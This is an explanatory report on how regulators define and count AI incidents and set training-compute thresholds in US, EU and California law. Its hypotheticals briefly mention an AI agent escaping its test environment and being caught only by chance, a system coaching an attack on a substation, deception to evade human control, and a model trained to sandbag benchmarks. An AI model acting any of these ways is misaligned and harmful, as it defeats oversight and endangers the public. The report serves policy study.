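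These questions give investigators a more specific test than "high probability", though "credible" and "effective" also have borderline cases. The Australian bureau reports a suggestion that states investigate too few serious incidents, based on the proportion of investigation reports that ICAO holds. That evidence is indirect, because nobody knows how many serious incidents there were.

Reporting seems to work better when the event is easy to recognise. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites an estimate that the US aviation authority's systems receive reports of 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife. Most reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed. People who report bird strikes also face little blame, which probably helps.

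### The nuclear scale

The International Atomic Energy Agency maintains the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES), which runs from 1 to 7, with each level roughly ten times as severe as the one below. The country where an event happens assigns the rating. The rating can be based on the event's effects on people and the environment, the loss of radiation barriers inside a plant, or damage to "defence in depth", the layers of safeguards between a fault and an accident. One criterion for Level 4 is at least one death from radiation, and one for Level 3 is a "near accident at a nuclear power plant with no safety provisions remaining".

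The Level 3 test resembles ICAO's question about remaining defences. It lets officials rate a harmless event as more serious than one that caused a small injury, which a realised-harm test can't do. But they can't rate a harmless event above Level 3, however bad the accident would have been.

INES ratings depend on how officials count events. In March 2011 Japan's nuclear regulator gave the accidents at three Fukushima Daiichi reactors separate ratings of Level 5. In April, with new estimates of the radiation released, it rated them together as a single Level 7 event.

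The scale mainly informs the public and other countries, so plant operators also need national reporting rules. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission lists specific equipment failures and safety actions that operators must report. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) describes a utility that notified the Commission in 2024 because a plant's secondary containment had been nonfunctional for eight hours. Nothing indicated that the reactor would melt down. The operator only had to know that the containment was out of service, not estimate the chance of a disaster.

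### Crashes involving automated driving

In June 2021 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) ordered manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes. Its Standing General Order covered driver-assistance systems, which a person must supervise, and automated driving systems, which can drive without supervision. A crash could be reportable if the system had been engaged at any time in the 30 seconds before it.

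This window makes reporting depend on timing rather than causation. If a driver takes control five seconds before hitting a barrier, the company can't avoid reporting by arguing that the human was driving. The window is also over-inclusive, because it covers a car that is rear-ended while waiting at a red light with its system engaged.

For driver-assistance systems, the crash also had to involve a death, a person taken to hospital, a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user, an airbag deployment or a vehicle that needed towing. Companies had to report such a crash within one day of learning about it, and had to file monthly reports of less severe crashes involving automated driving systems.

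NHTSA's first data release, in June 2022, listed 392 driver-assistance crashes, 273 of them involving Teslas. The agency warned against comparing manufacturers on these figures, which don't account for how far each company's cars had driven with the system on. Tesla's cars transmit crash data to the company, while some other manufacturers may learn of a crash only if a customer complains. A manufacturer that monitors its products well can therefore look more dangerous than one that doesn't, and the same could happen to AI developers.

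NHTSA changed the thresholds in June 2025. It extended the one-day deadline to five days, and towing alone no longer made a driver-assistance crash reportable. It also set a minimum of $1,000 in property damage for reporting minor crashes of automated driving systems. The agency evidently thought the earlier order brought in too many reports of little value. A fall in crash counts after the change could mean fewer crashes or only fewer reportable ones.

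### Numerical cut-offs for cyber incidents

EU cybersecurity law sets a general standard and adds numerical thresholds for some businesses. Under the NIS2 directive of 2022, an incident is significant if, among other tests, it "has caused or is capable of causing severe operational disruption". For cloud providers, search engines and some other digital businesses, a Commission regulation of October 2024 specifies which incidents are significant. They include any incident that causes, or could cause, a direct financial loss above €500,000 or 5% of the company's annual turnover, whichever is lower, and any complete outage of a cloud service that lasts more than 30 minutes.

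Banks and other financial firms follow a separate law, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA). A firm has to report an incident as "major" if it affects critical services and either involves successful malicious access that may lead to data losses or crosses at least two of several thresholds. These include more than 10% of the service's clients affected, more than two hours of downtime for a critical service, and costs above €100,000. If a bank's payment service fails for three hours and 12% of its clients lose access, the incident is major. If only 4% lose access and the cost is €60,000, the incident isn't major unless it crosses another threshold. Requiring two thresholds makes the result depend less on any one proxy for severity.

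Both sets of rules also say when to combine incidents. A company must treat incidents that are too small to report individually as one if they happen at least twice within six months, have the same apparent root cause and together meet the relevant criteria. For example, three cloud failures within six months that each cost a large provider €200,000 would together exceed the €500,000 threshold. The provider would have to report them if they appeared to share a cause, but not if their causes differed and they met no other test.

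The word "apparent" helps when a developer never learns whether two failures had the same origin, since the developer can act on what the evidence suggests. It may also reward a company for investigating less thoroughly. But unlike philosophical tests for the identity of events, these rules specify in advance how to add up losses.

### Three definitions of an AI incident

The AI Incident Database was among the first attempts to keep the same kind of records for AI. McGregor (2020) introduced it in *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* as a public archive of more than 1,000 reports, mostly from the press and academic publications. He modelled it on aviation records and on a catalogue that gives every known software vulnerability a number. Each AI incident likewise has one number, which links all the reports about it.

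Incident 3, for example, combined 18 reports about two crashes of Boeing 737 MAX 8 airliners, in October 2018 and March 2019. An aviation investigator would count two accidents, but the database listed them as one incident, presumably because the same flight-control software was involved both times.

Its editors later settled on a working definition of an incident, which Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) quote in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*: "an alleged harm or near harm event" to people, property or the environment in which an AI system "is implicated". "Alleged" means that editors can include an event before anyone has proved what happened. "Near harm" covers cases such as Uber's self-driving cars running red lights, where only the surroundings prevented an injury. The database has a separate category, "issues", for dangers that have not yet caused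 an event.

Another collection, the AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies Repository (AIAAIC), uses a different definition of an incident. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) quote it in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* as "a sudden known or unknown event that becomes public". The event must take the form of a disruption, loss, emergency or crisis, and must cause or potentially cause harm. An older version, quoted by Agarwal and Nene (2025) in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, didn't mention harm.

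The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, published a ladder of five terms in 2024:

- An AI hazard, as already noted, has the potential to turn into an AI incident, and the potential has to be plausible.
- A serious AI hazard could plausibly lead to a serious incident or a disaster.
- An AI incident is an event, circumstance or series of events in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction "directly or indirectly leads to" a listed harm. The list covers people's health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities and the environment.
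- A serious AI incident involves a graver version of those harms, such as a death or a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure.
- An AI disaster is a serious incident that disrupts a community or society and may exceed its capacity to cope.

Article 3(49) of the EU AI Act defines "serious incident" in similar wording. The table compares the OECD's two basic terms with the definitions from the databases.

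| Element | AI Incident Database | AIAAIC | OECD incident | OECD hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of thing | Event | Sudden event | Event, circumstance or series of events | Event, circumstance or series of events |
| Must harm occur? | No, near harm is enough | No, potential harm is enough | Yes | No |
| Harm to what? | People, property, environment | Not specified | Health, infrastructure, rights, property, communities, environment | As for an incident |
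| Link to AI | System "is implicated" | None in the definition itself | Direct or indirect | Could plausibly lead to an incident |
| Minimum severity | None | None | None | None |
| Must it become public? | Not in the definition | Yes | No | No |

Suppose an AI hiring tool rejects qualified women for three years before a newspaper finds out. This is plainly an incident under the OECD's wording, which covers circumstances, which can last for years, as well as violations of legal rights, such as discrimination. It is also an incident under the AI Incident Database's definition if unfair rejection counts as harm to people. It is a borderline case under AIAAIC's wording, because only the discovery was sudden.

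The definitions differ more on an agent that leaves its test environment but does no damage because an engineer happens to notice. The AI Incident Database's editors could call this a near harm, but they are unlikely to hear of it. AIAAIC would exclude it until it became public. The OECD would consider it at most a hazard. The OECD's test for a hazard is looser than ICAO's test for a serious incident, because it requires only that an accident be plausible, while ICAO's requires a high probability of one.

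AIAAIC's entries cover more than its definition suggests. Agarwal and Nene looked at several from 2024, including one about OpenAI using YouTube videos to train a model and one about journals that published papers with AI-written introductions. They judged that the YouTube entry would count as an incident only under some definitions, and that the journal entry did not meet the OECD wording they used. That wording covered an event where an AI system "caused harm", while the OECD's 2024 version also includes indirect links to harm.

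### What the database's editors found hard

Paeth and colleagues reviewed more than 750 incidents to find the ones that had given editors trouble. One difficulty was deciding when an incident started and ended. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear when the faulty part of the algorithm came into use. Some of the families' children went into foster care, so it is also unclear when the harm ended, or whether it has. The editors also had to decide whether to record the scandal as one incident or as a separate incident for each family.

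Repeated incidents caused similar problems for the database's editors. Reports about Tesla's driver assistance often group accidents together without the technical details that would distinguish them. Popular chatbots could produce far more repeats. If a chatbot has 100 million conversations a day and makes a harmful mistake in one of every million, editors would have to add 100 incidents daily. The database therefore classes an incident as a "variant" if it has the same causes, similar harms and the same AI systems as one already on record. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) proposes software that would help editors link new reports to existing incidents.

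Some harms are visible only in a large population. Incident 348 concerns a claim that YouTube recommended videos about election fraud disproportionately to people who already doubted the 2020 US election. It is unclear whether any one viewer suffered harm, but such recommendations could still harm society. The editors include such incidents, which they say are among the hardest to compare with others.

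The remaining difficulty is missing facts, because the database relies on public sources, which rarely include a system's logs or configuration. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, add that voluntary databases usually lack an agent's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces while it works. A mandatory regime would give investigators more of this information, but not logs that the company never kept. Causation is uncertain even with good records, because it depends on what would have happened without the AI system.

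One response is to record the uncertainty. A classification scheme used with the database marks each statement about an incident's technical cause as "known" or "potential". Another scheme, for classifying harms, gives raters detailed questions, which reduced their disagreements but did not end them.

The database also depends heavily on a few contributors. According to Agarwal and Nene, it held 657 incidents in May 2024, and four named people had submitted about half of them. Its contents therefore partly reflect what those people noticed and what the press covered, and the number of entries may rise simply because someone had more time to submit them.

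### Testing events against a case written in advance

An unclear definition is a bigger problem for a company with a legal deadline to report incidents than for a database, whose editors aren't fined for leaving an event out. Ortega objects that the OECD's terms give an AI provider no "clear algorithm" for deciding whether to report. In his example, a provider learns that someone will use its system to strengthen an attack that floods a water treatment plant's computers with traffic. The employees on duty may know too little about cyberattacks or water infrastructure to tell whether the attack "could plausibly" lead to serious harm.

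Ortega proposes that providers do much of this thinking before release. A provider would write a "national security case", a structured argument that its system doesn't pose national security risks. It would divide that conclusion into narrower claims and support each with evidence, such as tests of whether the system helps novices find software vulnerabilities. The provider would then have to report, within 24 hours of discovery, "any event which weakens a claim" in the case.

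In his example, a provider claims that its system cannot meaningfully help a technical person with no cyber expertise to carry out a certain attack on critical infrastructure. The provider later discovers that the system is coaching someone through such an attack on an electricity substation. The event counts as an incident even if the attack fails, because the coaching shows that the claim was false.

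Ortega says that other industries already have clear criteria, and the US lists of aviation and nuclear events support this claim. ICAO's definition of a serious incident supports it less, because its phrase "high probability of an accident" is about as vague as "could plausibly lead to". ICAO has had to supplement the definition with 20 examples and two further questions.

His proposal removes some vagueness when the claim is specific, but much of the remaining vagueness moves into the wording of the claims. Suppose a provider runs 500 trials in which novices try an attack with the system's help, and none succeeds. After release, about 10,000 novices try and one succeeds. That success refutes the claim "novices cannot do this with our system" but doesn't weaken the claim "fewer than 1% of novices will succeed", since the observed rate is 0.01%. If the claim was that the system gives no "meaningful"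 help, people can still disagree about whether it was refuted. Whether the provider has to report therefore depends on which of these claims it chose to make.

Ortega recognises part of this problem, noting that providers would have an incentive to make as few claims as possible. He suggests that a government agency could review each case before release. The agency could insist on broad claims, such as one that the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Broad claims would cover more events, but employees who learn of the attack on the water plant would then have to decide whether it shows an "unacceptable" risk, which is little easier than deciding what is plausible. Ortega leaves open how much evidence it takes to weaken a claim, and accepts that some events would remain hard to classify.

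Still, there are good reasons to move the decision. Specialists could work on the claims for weeks, before an incident gives the company a motive to read them narrowly, and the agency could reject evasive wording in advance. The proposal also handles unforeseen events fairly well. If a case includes the claim that its list of threats is comprehensive, a new kind of threat weakens that claim. One drawback is that two providers with different cases could have different duties after identical events, so a regulator couldn't easily compare their reports.

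Another procedure could be based on ICAO's questions and would need no written case. When an agent leaves its test environment, the provider could decide whether serious harm could credibly have followed and which defences remained to prevent it. If the agent was stopped only because an engineer happened to look at the right screen, the defences were limited. The provider would still have to judge what was credible, and that is harder for a new technology than for an aircraft with decades of accident records.

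### How one study counted 9,001 incidents

Anyone counting AI incidents has to decide which reports describe the same incident. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) had to do this in *Whose Risks Count?*, which compares AI incidents with the risks that companies disclose to US investors. They combined records from the AI Incident Database, AIAAIC and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which collects news reports automatically. They counted one harmful event, or one continuous episode, as one incident, and treated later lawsuits, investigations and recalls as part of it.

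Their procedure first joined records that shared a database number or a news article. A language model then screened the remaining OECD records and dropped those that reported no actual harm or in which AI had played no part. Software then grouped records that used similar words and had dates within 45 days of each other. A language model divided each group into incidents and was instructed to join reports of the same occurrence and keep similar but distinct occurrences separate. It also compared pairs of records that might have been separated by mistake. If it classified a pair as the same incident, two more runs checked the pair without access to the first answer, and the majority result was used.

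The model had to keep records separate when a match was uncertain. Allmendinger and colleagues reasoned that a missed match leaves a duplicate, while a wrong match erases an incident. This rule is sensible for a research archive, but it makes the total more likely to be too high than too low. The final count was 9,001 incidents since January 2016. The study's main figures come from the 1,901 incidents involving a company with investor filings from both before and after the incident.

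The difficulties Paeth and colleagues described appear in this dataset. Allmendinger and colleagues dated each incident by when the harm began if the records included that date. For 865 of the 1,901 incidents, they had to use the date under which a database listed the incident. One of these is a report that Meta continued to collect data from users under 18, a practice with no obvious start date.

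The grouping step could join records but not split them. A single record described a study that tested speech recognition systems from five companies and found that all of them made more errors with Black speakers, so the five systems count as one incident. The grouping rule kept separate records apart when different actors caused the same harm, so five separate reports could have produced five incidents. The screening step removed hazards from the OECD's records but did not apply to the AI Incident Database, whose definition includes near harms.

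The counting rule can change a finding. For 2016 to 2019, the 1,901 incidents include 92 "system failures", a category for systems that fail, make errors or come under attack. Companies never disclosed the relevant type of risk for 56 of them, or 61%. The other 36 all involved Tesla. Counting those 36 as one recurring failure would raise the undisclosed share to 56 of 57, or 98%. Merging all 36 would be extreme, but a regulator looking for product defects would have more reason to merge them than a regulator counting the people harmed.

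## The first compute thresholds for AI models, 2023 and 2024

Legislators could set a numerical threshold more easily for models than for incidents, because engineers can add up the arithmetic operations in a training run. Between October 2023 and September 2024, the US president, the European Union and the California Legislature each used that total to identify the most advanced models. They set thresholds of 10^25 or 10^26 operations but gave them different legal effects.

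### Why legislators chose training compute

These laws target models that could cause large-scale harm, but nobody can measure that danger before a model exists. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) explain how training compute can stand in for it. More training compute usually goes with a lower loss, which measures how badly a model predicts its data. A lower loss usually goes with greater capabilities, and greater capabilities with greater risk. None of these correlations is perfect, so they call compute a very crude proxy for risk. For example, if each of the three correlations were 0.8 and nothing else linked compute to risk, the correlation between compute and risk would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.5.

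They still prefer compute to the alternatives, mostly for practical reasons. A developer can estimate compute before training starts, but can't test for dangerous capabilities until there is a model. A cloud company can check how much computing power a customer used without seeing the model's design. Compute is also hard to fake. A company could train a model to do badly on a benchmark while keeping the ability it measures, but using less compute with the same methods produces a weaker model.

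Training with more compute also costs more, so a high threshold leaves out most start-ups and universities. Heim and Koessler estimate that a training run of 10^25 operations costs about $7 million and one of 10^26 about $70 million. They leave out the cost of staff and earlier experiments and assume that an Nvidia H100 processor rents for $1.80 an hour, which they call rather optimistic.

Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* adds that the most advanced language models had consistently been the ones trained with the most compute, although smaller models sometimes outperform larger ones. A regulator worried about abilities that no model had yet shown could therefore expect to see them first in the largest training runs.

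### How to count the operations

Developers usually estimate training compute from the size of the model and the amount of data. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, each parameter, or weight, takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. The computer then works backwards through the model to find out how to adjust each parameter, which takes about twice as much arithmetic, or four more operations. That makes six operations for each parameter and each token:

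C ≈ 6 × N × D

In the approximation C = 6ND, C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For a model with 100 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens, C is 6 × 10^11 × 2 × 10^13, or 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. This is above the EU threshold of 10^25 and about an eighth of the US threshold of 10^26.

Anyone who knows what hardware the developer used can check the estimate. Heim and Koessler calculate that one Nvidia A100 processor running at full speed for a week performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations. The example would need about 63,000 of these processors for a week, and more in practice because they rarely run at full speed.

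Some models have a "mixture of experts" design, which sends each token to only a few of the model's many sub-networks. For these models, N in the formula is the number of active parameters, the ones used for a given token, because the others add no computation. A model that has 1 trillion parameters, uses 100 billion of them for each token and trains on 20 trillion tokens again has a training compute of about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. Mistakenly using all 1 trillion parameters in the formula would give 1.2 × 10^26, which is above the American line too.

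In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) criticized the laws for not specifying how to treat these models, and recommended counting every expert because the model's performance depends on all of them. If this means adding up the arithmetic done on each expert, the total is still 1.2 × 10^25, since each expert trained on only its share of the tokens. The total would be ten times higher only if every expert had processed every token. The laws refer to computing power "used" in training, which seems to fit only the lower figure.

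Hooker's complaint is stronger for models that a developer trains separately and then combines. If three models, each trained with 4 × 10^24 FLOP, answer questions together, the law might count 4 × 10^24 or 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. If the law doesn't specify what to count, a numerical threshold can have borderline cases even when every fact about the training is known.

Legislators also had to decide which stages of training to count. A recital to the EU AI Act, which explains the law's purpose, includes fine-tuning (further training on additional data) and the generation of synthetic data. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the large initial run, because they say fine-tuning usually adds only about 1% to the compute and re-measuring every fine-tuned version would be a heavy burden. The largest share they know of is about 14%, apart from one small robotics model. A model with 9.5 ×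 10^24 FLOP of pre-training would stay under the EU's threshold with an extra 1% but exceed it with an extra 14%, which would bring the total to 1.08 × 10^25.

Heim and Koessler don't think the exact method matters much, because the compute used for the largest runs was growing about fourfold each year. This is reasonable for a regulator that wants to cover roughly the right group of models, but it doesn't help a developer at 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP who needs to know whether to notify anyone.

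### The US executive order of October 2023

President Joe Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) on AI on 30 October 2023. It contained both a vague description of dangerous models and a compute threshold. It defined a "dual-use foundation model" as one with broad training data, tens of billions of parameters and many uses, which performed well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Models that someone could easily modify to perform that well also counted. Examples of such tasks included helping non-experts to make biological weapons and evading human control through deception.

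The order required the Secretary of Commerce to define the technical conditions that would determine which models had to be reported, and to update them regularly. Until those conditions were defined, the reporting rules applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were primarily biological sequences. Companies with models above these thresholds had to tell the government about their training plans, how they protected the model's weights and the results of their safety tests.

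A fixed compute threshold ends most arguments about whether a model is dangerous, because the duty depends on the number of operations instead. The interim rule covered a useless model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations but not one trained with 9 × 10^25 that could help design a weapon. The order's remedy for such mistakes was the power to redefine the conditions.

The lower threshold for biology covered models trained "primarily" on biological sequences, a vague term. Hooker pointed out that a developer might avoid the threshold by keeping biological sequences below half of the training data, and that some models with biological abilities had been trained mostly on other data. She also questioned whether models became meaningfully more dangerous at 10^23 operations. xTrimoPGLM had already been trained with six times that much compute, without appearing much riskier than earlier models.

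The general threshold was meant for future models. According to Heim and Koessler, no developer had officially reported a model above 10^26 as of July 2024. But if training compute grew fourfold a year, a company training at 2.5 × 10^25 would reach the threshold a year later.

President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and AGORA, a database of AI laws, lists it as defunct in its entry *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*. A 2026 federal order instead calls for a classified benchmarking process that identifies "covered frontier models" by their cyber capabilities, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. This measures something closer to the danger than training compute, but a developer can't easily predict the result of a secret test before paying for training.

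### The EU's rebuttable presumption

The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, calls its class for the most capable models "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk". According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, a model belongs to this class if it has "high impact capabilities", which the Act defines as matching or exceeding those of the most advanced models, or if the European Commission decides that it has equivalent capabilities or impact. The Act uses training compute as evidence of high-impact capabilities and presumes that a model has them above 10^25 FLOP.

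A presumption shifts the burden of proof. The provider of the model with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP must notify the Commission within two weeks, and may argue at the same time that the model poses no systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold. The Commission then decides whether the arguments are good enough (EY, 2025). Under its guidelines of July 2025, they must rest on the model's capabilities. If the evidence is evenly balanced, the model presumably remains classified as having systemic risk.

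A model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP is not presumed to belong to the class, but it still can. For example, a developer might train a large "teacher" model and use its outputs to train a smaller "student" that is nearly as capable but falls below the threshold. Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* notes that Article 51 could still include such a model on the basis of benchmarks or other technical tools. Its provider has to judge whether the student matches the most advanced models, and "match" is vague because a model might equal the best ones at mathematics but be much worse at writing software.

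The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. It must consider the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act, which include the number of parameters, the quality and size of the training data, training compute, the types of input and output, performance on benchmarks, and the number of users. A model is also presumed to have a high impact on the EU market once its provider has made it available to 10,000 registered business users in the Union, according to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

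Annex XIII gives no weights for these criteria, so a provider can't calculate in advance whether its model will be designated. Designation reduces the risk of missing a dangerous model trained with little compute, but it also removes some of the certainty that made a numerical threshold attractive. A provider can at least wait for the Commission to decide, which it can't do when it has to judge its own model's capabilities.

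The Act still contained the 10^25 presumption on 27 July 2026. Heim and Koessler argued in 2024 that the Commission would have to update it as the frontier moved, because the Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. A model just above 10^25 was near the frontier in early 2024. If better models overtake it and the threshold stays the same, the presumption covers more and more models that no longer match the best, and their providers have better grounds for rebutting it.

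Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the thresholds when necessary, and mentions two reasons, algorithmic improvements and "increased hardware efficiency". These can support opposite changes. Better algorithms let a developer reach a given capability with less compute, which is a reason to lower the threshold. Cheaper hardware doesn't change what a model trained with 10^25 FLOP can do, as Heim and Koessler point out. It lets more companies afford that much compute, which might be a reason to raise the threshold and exempt smaller firms. But better algorithms also let smaller firms reach a given capability, so a regulator has to choose between overseeing more firms and accepting more risk.

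### SB 1047's test of compute and cost

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which never became law, would have required developers of "covered models" to be able to shut them down, to write and follow a safety protocol, and to hire an outside auditor each year. Before 2027, a covered model would have been one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. The developer would have reasonably assessed that cost using average market prices for cloud computing at the start of training.

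A model had to meet both conditions, so it could meet the operations condition and still fall outside the bill because its training cost too little. Heim and Koessler estimated that a run of 10^26 operations cost about $70 million, so a developer would have needed about 1.4 × 10^26 operations to reach $100 million. At an average cloud price of $3 an hour instead of $1.80, the run of 10^26 operations would cost about $117 million and the bill would have covered it. Whether the bill covered a model near the threshold could therefore depend on which cloud prices its developer averaged.

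The cost condition would also have raised the effective threshold over time. Heim and Koessler cite a finding that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years for machine-learning processors. If that continued, $100 million would pay for about 2.9 × 10^26 operations 2.1 years later. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the number of operations but, as Inside Global Tech notes, not the dollar figure, which was indexed to inflation. Even if the agency had lowered the compute threshold to 10^25, models that cost less than $100 million would not have been covered.

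Under a separate test for fine-tuning, anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, became the developer of a new covered model. An earlier version, described in a California Assembly analysis, had no cost condition for fine-tuning. Adding one probably made little difference at first, since 3 × 10^25 operations cost about $21 million at the same prices, but it would have excluded some models once prices had fallen by more than half.

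The bill also regulated "derivatives" of covered models, but one clause was ambiguous. The clause covered a copy fine-tuned with computing power "not exceeding" 3 × 10^25 operations, "the cost of which" exceeds $10 million. If "the cost of which" refers to the computing power actually used, the clause excludes a copy that someone fine-tuned for $50,000. If it refers to the ceiling, that copy is a derivative. The Legislature probably meant the ceiling, because the bill required developers to plan for modifications that remove safeguards, and such modifications can be cheap.

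The table applies the three laws to four invented general-purpose models, using Heim and Koessler's estimate of cost.

| Model | Executive order | EU AI Act | SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 10^24 FLOP, $6m; a student model as capable as the best | Not covered | Covered on its capabilities, or if the Commission designates it | Not covered |
| 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, $8m | Not covered | Presumed covered | Not covered |
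| 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, $84m | Covered | Presumed covered | Not covered |
| 2 × 10^26 FLOP, $140m; performs poorly | Covered | Presumed covered, with a good case for rebuttal | Covered |

Only the EU's design can correct the error if the compute threshold wrongly includes or excludes an individual model, because it keeps the underlying test of capability. That test is vague, and someone still has to apply it.

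### Hooker's objections and the first-filter reply

Hooker published her essay in July 2024, while California was still debating SB 1047. She concluded that compute thresholds were "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She complained that no government had explained why it chose 10^25 or 10^26 rather than another number. To justify such a choice scientifically, researchers would have to predict which dangerous abilities appear at which scale, and Hooker argued that they can't do this reliably. Scaling laws, the formulas that relate compute to performance, had worked mainly for predicting a model's loss, and researchers often derived them from fewer than 100 models.

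She also argued that the relationship between compute and performance was changing quickly. On one public leaderboard, the average score of the best models with fewer than 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperformed BLOOM, with 176 billion.

This evidence shows that developers were getting more out of small models, but it doesn't quite show that compute matters less. It compares models by their number of parameters, and training compute also depends on the amount of data. By the formula above, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 22 times as many tokens uses as much compute as a 176-billion-parameter one. The evidence also compares newer models with older ones, and the best models of a given year could still be the ones trained with the most compute. It therefore supports updating a threshold more clearly than abandoning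 one.

Her objection about what happens after training is harder to answer. A developer can improve a finished model by letting it work through a problem in steps, choose the best of several answers or search for documents. Almost none of this adds to training compute. Heim and Koessler accept an estimate that improvements after pre-training can be worth a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. At the lower end, a model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP could perform like one trained with 2.5 × 10^25. They suggest setting the threshold about ten times lower to allow for future improvements, and doubt that such techniques would let a model skip several generations. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still calls falling compute needs the most widely discussed structural threat to this kind of regulation, and lists compute used after training among the things that thresholds miss.

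Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* correctly argues that a threshold gives companies another reason to use less compute. But they already had a strong financial reason, since halving a run of 10^26 operations saves about $35 million at Heim and Koessler's prices. The extra incentive probably matters only to a developer slightly above a threshold.

Hooker proposed replacing fixed thresholds with a relative one. Each year, regulators would examine the top 5% to 10% of models, ranked by an index that combines compute with other measures, such as tests for particular dangers. She compared this to the EU's poverty line, which is 60% of median income and so moves with incomes. The threshold would adjust as the technology changed, without new legislation, and the index could rank a small model higher if it was dangerous. But a developer wouldn't know before training whether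 its model would be in the top 10%, because that depends on what its competitors release. A percentile also selects the same share of models every year, regardless of how many are dangerous.

Heim and Koessler agree that regulators shouldn't use compute to determine how dangerous a model is. They want it used only as an initial filter to select models for closer examination. Regulators would then evaluate those models' capabilities to decide what safeguards each one needs. Heim and Koessler also argue that cruder measures should trigger lighter duties, and that developers should be able to drop precautions if their model turns out to be safe. They say Hooker overlooks compute's use as a filter and describes existing laws inaccurately.

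The description of thresholds as a filter fits the executive order, which required only reports, and mostly fits the EU's Act, which allows rebuttal. It fits SB 1047 less well, because the shutdown and audit duties would have applied to every covered model, including harmless ones. Hooker's objection also still holds in one respect, because a filter corrects only one of the two errors a threshold can produce. Later tests can release a harmless model above the threshold, but nobody runs those tests on a dangerous model below it unless another provision covers that model, as designation can in the EU.

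### Newsom's reasons for the veto

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) said a key question was whether to base the threshold on a model's cost and number of computations or on the system's actual risks. He thought a law limited to the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove equally or more dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system operated in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and that it would have applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system.

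So Newsom thought the threshold covered both too little and too much. Changing it can't fix both problems, because a lower threshold would cover more basic functions and a higher one would leave out more small models. His remark about high-risk settings also suggests a different kind of trigger, based on how people use a system. Heim and Koessler also want separate rules for risks that come from how people use AI, such as discrimination in hiring, and say compute thresholds usually make no sense for those risks. But a trigger based on use can't apply until someone has decided what a model is for.

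Newsom also wanted a law that could adapt to the technology. SB 1047 would have let an agency change the compute threshold starting in 2027, but its fixed cost condition would still have excluded the cheaper models that worried him. He rejected waiting for a catastrophe before acting, and the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reported that he had enlisted experts to help the state.

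A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which kept the threshold of 10^26 operations but replaced the training-cost condition with a revenue test for some duties. Like the bill he vetoed, SB 53 doesn't cover small specialised models, but it imposes much lighter duties on developers. Heim and Koessler's argument that a crude measure should carry light duties therefore fits SB 53 better than the vetoed bill.

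## Revenue tests, modified models and cheaper training, 2025 and 2026

By the time Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, developers had found ways to make models much more capable without adding much training compute. The threshold of 10^26 operations still separated large training runs from small ones, but it had become a poorer guide to which models were most capable. California, and later New York, kept the threshold and added a test of the developer's revenue. Some people proposed regulating AI companies as a whole instead of particular models.

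### Better models from smaller training runs

In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons in steps before answering. It does better on many tasks when given more time and computing power per question, neither of which counts toward a training threshold. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, say that SB 1047 almost certainly would not have covered o1-mini. They cite Microsoft research that put the model at about 100 billion parameters, but warn that the figure could be wrong. By the formula C = 6ND, a model of that size would need about 167 trillion pre-training tokens to reach 10^26 operations.

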